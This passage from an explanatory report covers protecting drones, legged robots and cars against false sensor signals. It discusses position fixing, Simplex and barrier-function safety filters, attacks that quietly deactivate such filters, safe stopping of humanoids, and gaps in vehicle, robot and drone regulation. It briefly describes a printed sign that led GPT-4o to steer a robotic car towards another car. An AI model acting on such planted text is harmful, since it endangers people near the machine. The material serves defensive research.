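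A drone can find its absolute position by matching its camera image to stored aerial photographs, so the error doesn't accumulate. The drone needs enough light, recognisable ground and reasonably recent photographs. The matching can fail over fresh snow, a uniform field or open water.

Terrain matching works in the dark. The drone subtracts its height above the ground, measured by radar or laser, from its height above sea level. If these are 120 and 300 metres, the ground below is at 180. After collecting a series of ground heights hₖ at estimated positions xₖ, the software looks for the shift d that best fits a stored height map H:

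minimise over d: Σₖ [ hₖ − H(xₖ + d) ]²

The method can usually find a position over hills, where one shift fits much better than the rest, but not over a plain, where all shifts fit equally well.

A drone needs three sources of absolute position to identify a false one, and satellite signals, photographs and terrain would together provide them. An attacker could still mislead a camera with a projected pattern or a lidar with false pulses, but would have to falsify two sources consistently to outvote the third. The extra sensors and maps add weight and cost, which matters most for small drones, which currently have the fewest alternatives.

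### What this means for legged robots

The tests of software sensors, PID-Piper, DeLorean and ARMOR all used drones or wheeled vehicles, although ARMOR's training method comes from work on legged robots. In 2020, Lee's team used a teacher with privileged information to train a quadruped to walk over difficult ground, but according to *ARMOR* that work assumed normal sensor conditions.

The closest evidence on walking robots is about tolerating false readings rather than recovering from them. Shi's retrained ANYmal stayed upright with orientation errors of 5 degrees, and the humanoid in *Blind Dexterity* balanced without an IMU. Neither robot had to identify a false sensor while moving and replace its readings.

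While a legged robot keeps a foot planted, its joint angles show how its body is moving relative to that foot, which is information a drone lacks. Sound aimed at the IMU or a false satellite signal doesn't change these angles, but the measurement fails when the foot slips. A quadruped can also stop and lower itself to the ground using its joint sensors, so it needs to replace the untrusted sensor for only a second or two. A humanoid with one foot in the air has to regain its balance first.

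## Can an independent safety layer stop a dangerous movement?

A safety layer checks each command before it reaches the motors and blocks or changes any that would lead to a crash, whereas recovery methods give the controller a better estimate to work from. The layer works the same way whether the bad command comes from a software fault, a misleading sign or a learned policy in an unfamiliar situation. But it has to calculate where the command would take the machine, usually with the same sensors as everything else on board.

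### A simple controller behind a complex one

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, has three parts. A complex controller drives the machine in normal conditions. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can test it exhaustively. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the machine is about to leave a safe region. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the simple controller and the decision module in advance, so the complex controller can use unverified machine learning. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which applies the design to drones, both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data, so a false reading reaches both.

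The switch to the simple controller has to happen while that controller can still save the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A car therefore counts as safe only if it can also keep avoiding a collision from that point on.

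Run-time assurance means checking and correcting commands during operation. In May 2016, one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, saved a student pilot who passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

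A human pilot was the complex controller in that case, but Hobbs and colleagues explain that the safety mechanism doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Engineers don't have to repeat the proof each time they retrain a neural network. This is a large advantage, because testing alone can't show that a complex controller is safe enough. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that occurs about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need 114,000 years to fly that long.

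Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, added more checks during operation so that the backup controller did not need to be verified in advance. In one case study, their method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. As in the Arizona rescue, the danger came from the commands rather than the sensors.

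### The smallest safe change

Simplex replaces the whole command at once. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a quantity h, calculated from the machine's state x, that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The safety filter takes the planner's command u₀ and looks for the nearest command that keeps h from becoming negative:

minimise over u: |u − u₀|², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k·h(x)

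Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and k is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and can fall quickly, so most commands pass unchanged. At the edge, h must not fall.

Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at a speed v of 3 metres per second and can brake at a rate a of 3 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 1.5 metres, to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, a suitable function is

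h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the room that would be left after an emergency stop. If the command u is an acceleration, the constraint becomes

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

With k at 1 per second, the filter starts to slow the robot 4.5 metres from the wall and brakes gradually. A larger k delays the braking. At the extreme, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 1.5 metres away, then brakes as hard as it can, like a Simplex switch.

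### When the measured distance is wrong

If a false reading adds 2 metres to the measured distance, the robot hits the wall at full speed before the late-braking filter acts. The filter is set to act when the reading falls to 1.5 metres, but by then the robot would be half a metre beyond the wall. The gradual filter starts 2.5 metres from the wall, but the robot still hits it at about 2.2 metres per second.

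If the reading is too large by b, the filter calculates

ĥ = h + b

and keeps ĥ from becoming negative, which guarantees only that h ≥ −b. When the robot reaches the wall at full speed, h is −1.5. That is above −2, so the crash doesn't violate the filter's constraint.

A filter can therefore contain a bad command from a planner or policy, but it can't guarantee this when it relies on the same corrupted state estimate. In the CHAI experiments, a printed sign led GPT-4o to tell a small robotic car to proceed towards another car. A filter with a working distance sensor could have stopped the car, because the sign didn't falsify any distance. The filter would be less useful for the drone that chose the wrong roof, because a gentle landing there may not break any speed or distance limit. A plan checker would have to catch that error.

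An attacker can also target the safety filter itself. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström, 2024) describes false measurements that shift the state estimate towards the middle of the safe region, so the filter accepts commands it should have blocked. The attacker doesn't need a mathematical model of the machine, which makes this easier than many stealthy attacks. Disabling the filter causes harm only if something then issues a dangerous command, but the same false estimate may lead the planner to do so.

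### Leaving room for error

If the estimation error never exceeds ε, designers can make the filter keep ĥ above ε instead of above zero. With ε at 2 metres, the late-braking filter starts braking at a measured distance of 3.5 metres, and the robot stops just in time despite the false reading. But when the reading is correct, the robot stops 2 metres short of the wall. A robot that has to reach a shelf or charging station couldn't do its job with that margin.

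*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested such a margin on a modified Segway, which balances on two wheels. It can't brake at once, because its wheels must first roll forward to tilt it back. The filter therefore calculated a backup manoeuvre one second ahead, 250 times a second, and allowed only commands that kept this manoeuvre safe.

The team drove the Segway at 1 metre per second towards a line it was not supposed to cross. A camera estimated its position, and the team set ε at 0.4 metres after comparing the estimates with more accurate measurements. With an ordinary filter, the robot crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed on the safe side. The robot and its estimated position both stayed on the safe side when the filter included the margin.

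The error in this test came from the camera's normal operation, and an attacker doesn't have to stay within 0.4 metres. A better bound would be the largest error an attacker could cause without triggering the detector. In the earlier example, the undetected drift was 6 metres a minute, so a drone with no independent position fix would have to widen its margin by 6 metres every minute. If its permitted area were 100 metres wide, it would have no safe space left after about eight minutes.

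These filters are also harder to design. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) says that barrier functions that allow for measurement error are strictly harder to construct than ordinary ones, and that no published method was known for learning them from data. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) proposes such a method. Too much protection can also make the machine move badly. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that very high robustness settings make the command fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the state.

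### A drone with two possible positions

A filter can also handle false readings of any size, provided that enough sensors are still correct. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker controls at most s sensors. Their software leaves out each possible set of s sensors in turn and calculates which states fit the remaining readings, allowing for normal noise. The filter then looks for a command that would be safe in all of those states.

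This requires fewer sensors than secure state estimation, which has to identify the true state. The remaining readings must still determine the state when any s sensors are removed, rather than any 2s. If one distance sensor reads 1.5 metres and another reads 3.5, the robot can't tell which is right, but it can brake as if the wall were 1.5 metres away.

The team tested the filter on a real drone flying a loop inside a square 6 metres wide. The software received two copies of the drone's position, and the attack falsified one of them. The drone first flew with an ordinary filter, and the team switched on the secure filter after the attack began.

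| False reading, measured from the centre | With the ordinary filter | With the secure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2.5 m | Left the square | Returned and resumed its loop |
| True position plus random noise | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| A quarter of the true position | Left the square | Returned and resumed its loop |
| True position plus 1.5 m | Left the square | Stayed safe, but kept further from one side |

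The ordinary filter withstood only one of the attacks, the random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 metres. As with the learned walking policies, performance under random errors poorly predicted performance under attack. Dividing the position by four works much like Arnström's attack, because a drone 2.8 metres from the centre appears to be only 0.7 metres from it.

The experiment was easier for the defence than a real attack would be. The two positions were copies of a single estimate, so they matched exactly until the attack began. The team also falsified the data on a separate onboard computer, while the flight controller kept using the correct estimate to balance the drone and control its speed. A false satellite signal could corrupt both positions and the flight controller's estimate at once. Tan and colleagues plan to test independent estimates and physical attacks on the sensors.

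Sometimes no command is safe for every possible position. If one reading puts the drone at the left edge of the safe area and another puts it at the right, moving either way could take it outside. In that case the drone received a command to stay still, but it needs a correct velocity estimate to do that. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to machines that linear equations don't describe well.

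### Separate sensors and lower speeds

Giving the filter its own sensors addresses the problem more directly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, notes that different kinds of sensors and algorithms have fewer failures in common than copies of one system. For example, a robot could navigate by satellite and camera while a short-range laser scanner sent data only to the filter. An attacker would then also have to falsify the scanner's readings to drive the robot into a wall.

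The extra sensor adds cost and weight, and it stops the robot needlessly whenever it detects an obstacle that isn't there. It also protects only against dangers it can measure. A laser scanner can keep a drone away from a building but not out of restricted airspace, because the airspace boundary exists only as coordinates on a map.

The filter also needs a separate computer. In the ASGARD study, the attacker overwrote the drone's commands after the policy had produced them, so a filter placed before that point would have checked commands that never reached the motors. The Go2 robot dog reportedly had a command that switched off obstacle avoidance. A filter is safest as the last step before the motors, with settings that the main computer can't change.

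A machine can also slow down when its sensors disagree. At 1 metre per second, the robot in the wall example needs only 17 centimetres to stop. Slowing down doesn't correct the false reading, so the robot may still hit the wall, but with a ninth of the energy. It also gives a detector three times as long to raise the alarm before the robot reaches the wall. The drawback is lost speed, and an attacker who can keep the sensors disagreeing can keep the machine slow.

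### Stopping without falling

The command a safety layer should use to stop a machine depends on the type of machine. A wheeled robot can brake and stand still, but a drone has to land because it falls if its motors stop. From a height of 10 metres, a 2-kilogram drone would hit the ground at about 14 metres per second, with nearly 200 joules of energy.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* calculates that a 50-kilogram quadruped moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight has after falling 1.5 metres. Cutting the robot's power leaves it with this energy but no way to balance, so it falls while still moving forward. The survey rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots, complex for quadrupeds and impossible for drones, which are likely to be destroyed.

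A humanoid can be dangerous even when standing still. If an 80-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 630 joules, nearly three times the energy of the moving quadruped. "It can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva said of a humanoid that loses power, in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

An ordinary emergency stop, which cuts the power at once, can therefore cause an accident. The American company Agility Robotics had a similar problem when it added an external safety controller to its humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the robot fell if communication with that controller failed. The company was describing an ordinary fault, but an attacker who could jam such a link could easily make the robot fall.

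Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. The stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has halted gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even so, Agility kept its robots behind physical barriers in workplaces.

In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. When the robot detects someone, it moves away, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Legged humanoids are still less predictable than similar machines on wheels and pose a bigger risk to people nearby, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

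Digit detects people using artificial intelligence and several kinds of vision-based sensor, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, gave no further detail about the sensors. An attacker might therefore alter the scene to hide a person from the safety system, or to make the robot sit down when nobody is there. Sitting down unnecessarily is much less dangerous, though an attacker could trigger it repeatedly to keep stopping work.

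The German company Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling over. Mint attributes the claim to the company's founder and reports no test results. Dexmate, an American company, avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheeled bases that hold the heavy battery and electronics.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots, but excludes drones, road vehicles and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it would not cover many remotely driven robot dogs. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the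 American trade association A3, said the standard has to deal with new hazards such as falls after a loss of power, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She expects publication around May 2028. A study group at IEEE, the engineers' association, has also called for stability measurements and standards for how robots respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report.

A robot must keep its balance throughout a controlled stop until it is down. If an attack has corrupted a humanoid's IMU and the robot can't sit down safely using its joint sensors, an inward collapse like the one Neura describes may be the least harmful option.

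## Do laws and standards require protection against false signals?

The main American, European and UN rules on cars, robots and drones do not require manufacturers to test their machines with false signals. Most of the rules deal with software, networks and how companies manage risk. Some also mention sensors, and UN Regulation 155, on the cyber security of road vehicles, goes into the most detail.

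### What the car regulation lists

Regulation 155 works through type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell it. In June 2023, 58 parties to the underlying treaty were applying the regulation, according to *UN Regulation No. 155*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. The European Union has required it for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. The United States never joined the treaty and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

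The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) oversees the rules. The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs some of the vehicle's functions. Its Annex 5 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, along with mitigations. These entries come closest to false sensor signals:

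| Threat in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including GNSS messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Works only where the satellites authenticate their data |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Little use against a loudspeaker or a false lidar pulse |
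| Falsifying what a sensor measures, such as with a magnet near the gearbox | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | A magnet needs no access to the car's computers |
| Falsifying driving data, such as speed or mileage | Access control, and possibly comparing data from different sources | Comparing sources could expose a false sensor |

The annex covers false sensor signals, but most of the defences it lists for them are meant for computer networks. The most useful advice, to compare data from different sources, is only a suggestion and is listed beside threats such as mileage fraud.

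No entry in the regulation's annex describes a scene altered to mislead a vehicle. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a misleading patch on the road leaves every component working normally. A manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include such a patch, but an approval authority would find it harder to refuse to approve a car over a threat that the annex doesn't list.

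### The dispute over satellite messages

In January 2023, a representative of the engineers' association SAE International asked a UN working party to reconsider the satellite example, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). He accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence, but objected to listing it before it was widely available in production. The International Telecommunication Union confirmed that nobody had deployed it yet.

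The British expert thought this was a misunderstanding, because the regulation doesn't mandate any technology. The SAE expert agreed about the wording but said the example could become a requirement in practice, as had already happened to one parts supplier. The American expert added that the text listed no alternatives, although other technology could perform equally well.

A supplement that took effect in January 2024 changed the spoofing examples, partly because some referred to outdated radio technology, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The current text still includes GNSS messages as an example. Authentication has become more practical since the dispute, at least for cars that use Galileo, because OSNMA is now in service.

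The word "messages" leaves another gap, because a car that checks OSNMA tags would verify the message, as the annex asks, but could still accept a replayed signal.

EU law requires the newest tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours and journeys, to use OSNMA so that drivers and hauliers can't easily falsify the record. The requirement doesn't extend to the system that steers the lorry.

### How to comply without a spoofing test

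Engineers developing a car that combines GNSS, an IMU and lidar to find its position would probably follow ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021 on cyber security in vehicle development. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, writes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to this standard.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list possible attacks and rate the harm each could do. They then rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the time, expertise, equipment and opportunity it requires. The two ratings together give a risk level, and the company can reduce the risk or give reasons for accepting it.

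The engineers could reasonably rate Shen's attack on sensor fusion as difficult, because the attacker has to follow the car while transmitting false GPS signals. They could also point out that fusion kept the error small most of the time. That argument would be weak if it omitted the periods when the error grew exponentially, but the reviewer would notice the omission only if they knew the research.

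Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to do "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval, but it doesn't specify the tests. The manufacturer could test by changing the position data inside the software, or test only whether the car rejects forged network messages. The authority then tests a sample of the defences, either itself or together with the manufacturer. It concentrates on the risks rated high in the risk assessment, so an independent test of the defences against spoofing is less likely if the engineers rate spoofing as a low risk.

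The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a threat in Annex 5 or tested too little, and it can withdraw approval later. The certificate for the manufacturer's security management lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report at least once a year on attacks and on whether its defences still work. But it can only report attacks it recognises, and a spoofed car may look in the data like a car with poor reception.

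### Between security and safety

Two other standards deal with safe function. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but can't handle the situation, such as a camera system that misreads a worn lane line.

Neither these standards nor ISO/SAE 21434 clearly covers the grey road patch in Sato and Shen's experiments, because nothing on the car is broken and nobody has entered its network. Engineers could naturally consider an accidental stain that looked like the patch under ISO 21448, but deliberate attacks belong under the security standard. A company's safety and security teams could each assume that the other was dealing with the patch.

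ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses dangerous errors by AI components in road vehicles. Engineers could use it to examine how a vision model responds to adversarial patterns, but it doesn't list attacks that every model must withstand. The EU's AI Act names inputs designed to mislead a model among the threats to high-risk systems, but it leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own legislation. Its high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products don't yet apply.

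The first global rules for fully automated driving may eventually close part of this gap. A UN forum approved them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but they were not in force in early December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

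Under the UN regulation on automated driving systems, manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Regulators are expected to check whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Whether a road altered to deceive the system counts as reasonably foreseeable is open to interpretation. In September 2026, a UN task force was still reviewing the regulation's cyber-security requirements, according to an agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs.

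Draft guidance on incident reporting points towards a narrower reading. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a change that would make any cyber threat to a safety-relevant control unit reportable and delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. Altering a road to mislead a vehicle doesn't directly threaten a control unit, so a company could conclude that it didn't have to report such an attack as a cyber-security issue.

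### Robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers most robots sold in the EU but excludes aircraft and ordinary road vehicles. Its clause on protection against corruption requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazard. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software.

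The clause clearly covers an intruder who replaces a robot's balance software. It is less clear whether it covers sound that falsifies the IMU's readings, because the sensor really is shaking and nobody has altered any stored data. A separate, broader clause requires control systems to withstand outside influences where the risks justify it, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. This could cover attacks that use a loudspeaker or a printed sign, but the regulation doesn't define what is foreseeable or set a test.

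Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess machines in which a self-learning system performs a safety function. National authorities can order unsafe products off the market.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network, which includes most modern robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties include protecting data and commands from unauthorised changes, controlling access and fixing vulnerabilities. They fit the Unitree flaws well but false satellite signals much less well, because a receiver processes a false signal exactly as designed.

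The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added cyber-security requirements for cases where an intrusion could affect safety. It was written mainly for robot arms and is of little use for walking robots. ISO 25785-1, a standard planned for around 2028, is more relevant because it covers robots that must balance actively. It is meant to address hazards such as falls after a loss of power. A false tilt reading can cause the same fall while the motors are running, so the standard would also need a test for that.

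For comparison, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici's *SoK* scores humanoids by matching 39 known attacks with 35 defences and weighting the results by risk. Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit scored from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent. A buyer could use such a score to compare robots, but it doesn't show whether a robot stays upright during an attack on its IMU.

### Drones and aircraft

Aviation authorities address GNSS interference directly, but mostly through advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert in January 2024 on recognising and handling GPS disruption. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency first published a similar bulletin in 2022. Both documents mainly recommend training, procedures and other means of navigation. This advice suits an airliner, which has pilots and several other instruments, but is little help to a small drone.

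*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely only on GPS to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home. In the United States, the ordinary rules for drones under 55 pounds don't require an airworthiness certificate or a spoofing test. They usually require the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which lets a person notice when it drifts, but this safeguard is lost when the drone flies out of sight. The FAA's 2025 proposal for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight included general cyber-security duties but didn't specify any spoofing attacks that a drone must withstand.

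The FAA requires drones to broadcast their identity, position, speed and height through a system called Remote ID. Sharifi and colleagues describe the system as highly insecure. The broadcasts could also help an attacker plan a spoofing attack, because gradual capture depends on knowing where the target is. Once the attack succeeds, a drone that broadcasts its GPS position would report the false one, which would show the attacker that the spoofing had worked.

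European rules require some classes of drone to protect the command link from unauthorised access and to behave predictably when the link fails. Operators of riskier flights must also assess what happens if an outside service such as GNSS fails. A drone that lands safely when it loses the GNSS signal may satisfy that assessment and still follow a false signal that never drops out.

The 2012 proposal from the University of Texas would have gone further. Shepard and colleagues wanted navigation systems on non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds (8 kilograms) to be tested against four fixed attack scenarios, which a laboratory could reproduce without transmitting false signals outdoors. A system would pass each test if it detected the attack or was unaffected by it.

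This is still more specific than the general American and European drone rules, but requiring only detection would be lenient, because a drone could raise the alarm and then crash, as Choi's did. The Texas team recognised that a drone also needs a suitable mode for flying without GPS, but the pass rule as they described it didn't test that mode. The four scenarios also covered only satellite signals, so they didn't test whether a drone would follow a patterned umbrella.

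### Should attack tests be compulsory?

Shepard and colleagues argued for compulsory tests on safety grounds. They expected thousands of civil drones to share the sky within a few years, and thought hijacking, collisions and property damage were likely if manufacturers ignored spoofing. They also wanted receivers in critical infrastructure to resist spoofing. They conceded that no defence is foolproof, but thought the available ones would greatly improve security.

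Evidence since then supports testing the finished machine. In two studies, testing a complete system overturned an expectation based on its parts. Wang's team found that attacks on traffic-sign recognition rarely transferred to commercial cars, and Shen's team found weaknesses in sensor fusion, which engineers had trusted.

Opponents in the vehicle industry and among its regulators have different objections. SAE International opposed listing a defence that suppliers couldn't yet buy. The American expert said other technology might perform as well, which is an argument for testing results, since a test would let a manufacturer use any defence that works.

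The Netherlands comes closer to opposing tests themselves. Its 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would regulate AI in vehicles through a company's processes for data, development, validation and monitoring, without AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Repeated approval is a serious concern because a manufacturer may change its software many times a year. But a laboratory could replay recorded attacks automatically after each update, which would take much less work than a new approval.

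A harder problem is that nobody has agreed what to test. Sharifi and colleagues report that small drones have no standard benchmarks for withstanding jamming, and that studies use different attackers and measures. Any fixed set of attacks would also encourage manufacturers to design for those attacks. PercepGuard missed nearly every attack once researchers redesigned their umbrella pattern to evade it, and a published list of test attacks would have contained only the original pattern.

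Regulators could reduce this problem by testing machines against an attacker who adapts to the defence, and by limiting how far the attack can divert them. Quinonez's measure, the greatest deviation that an undetected attack can cause in a given time, would suit such a rule. For a car, the limit could be the distance to the edge of its lane. The manufacturer could meet this limit with better receivers, cameras or lower speeds, but would have to let testers attack the car to try to exceed it.
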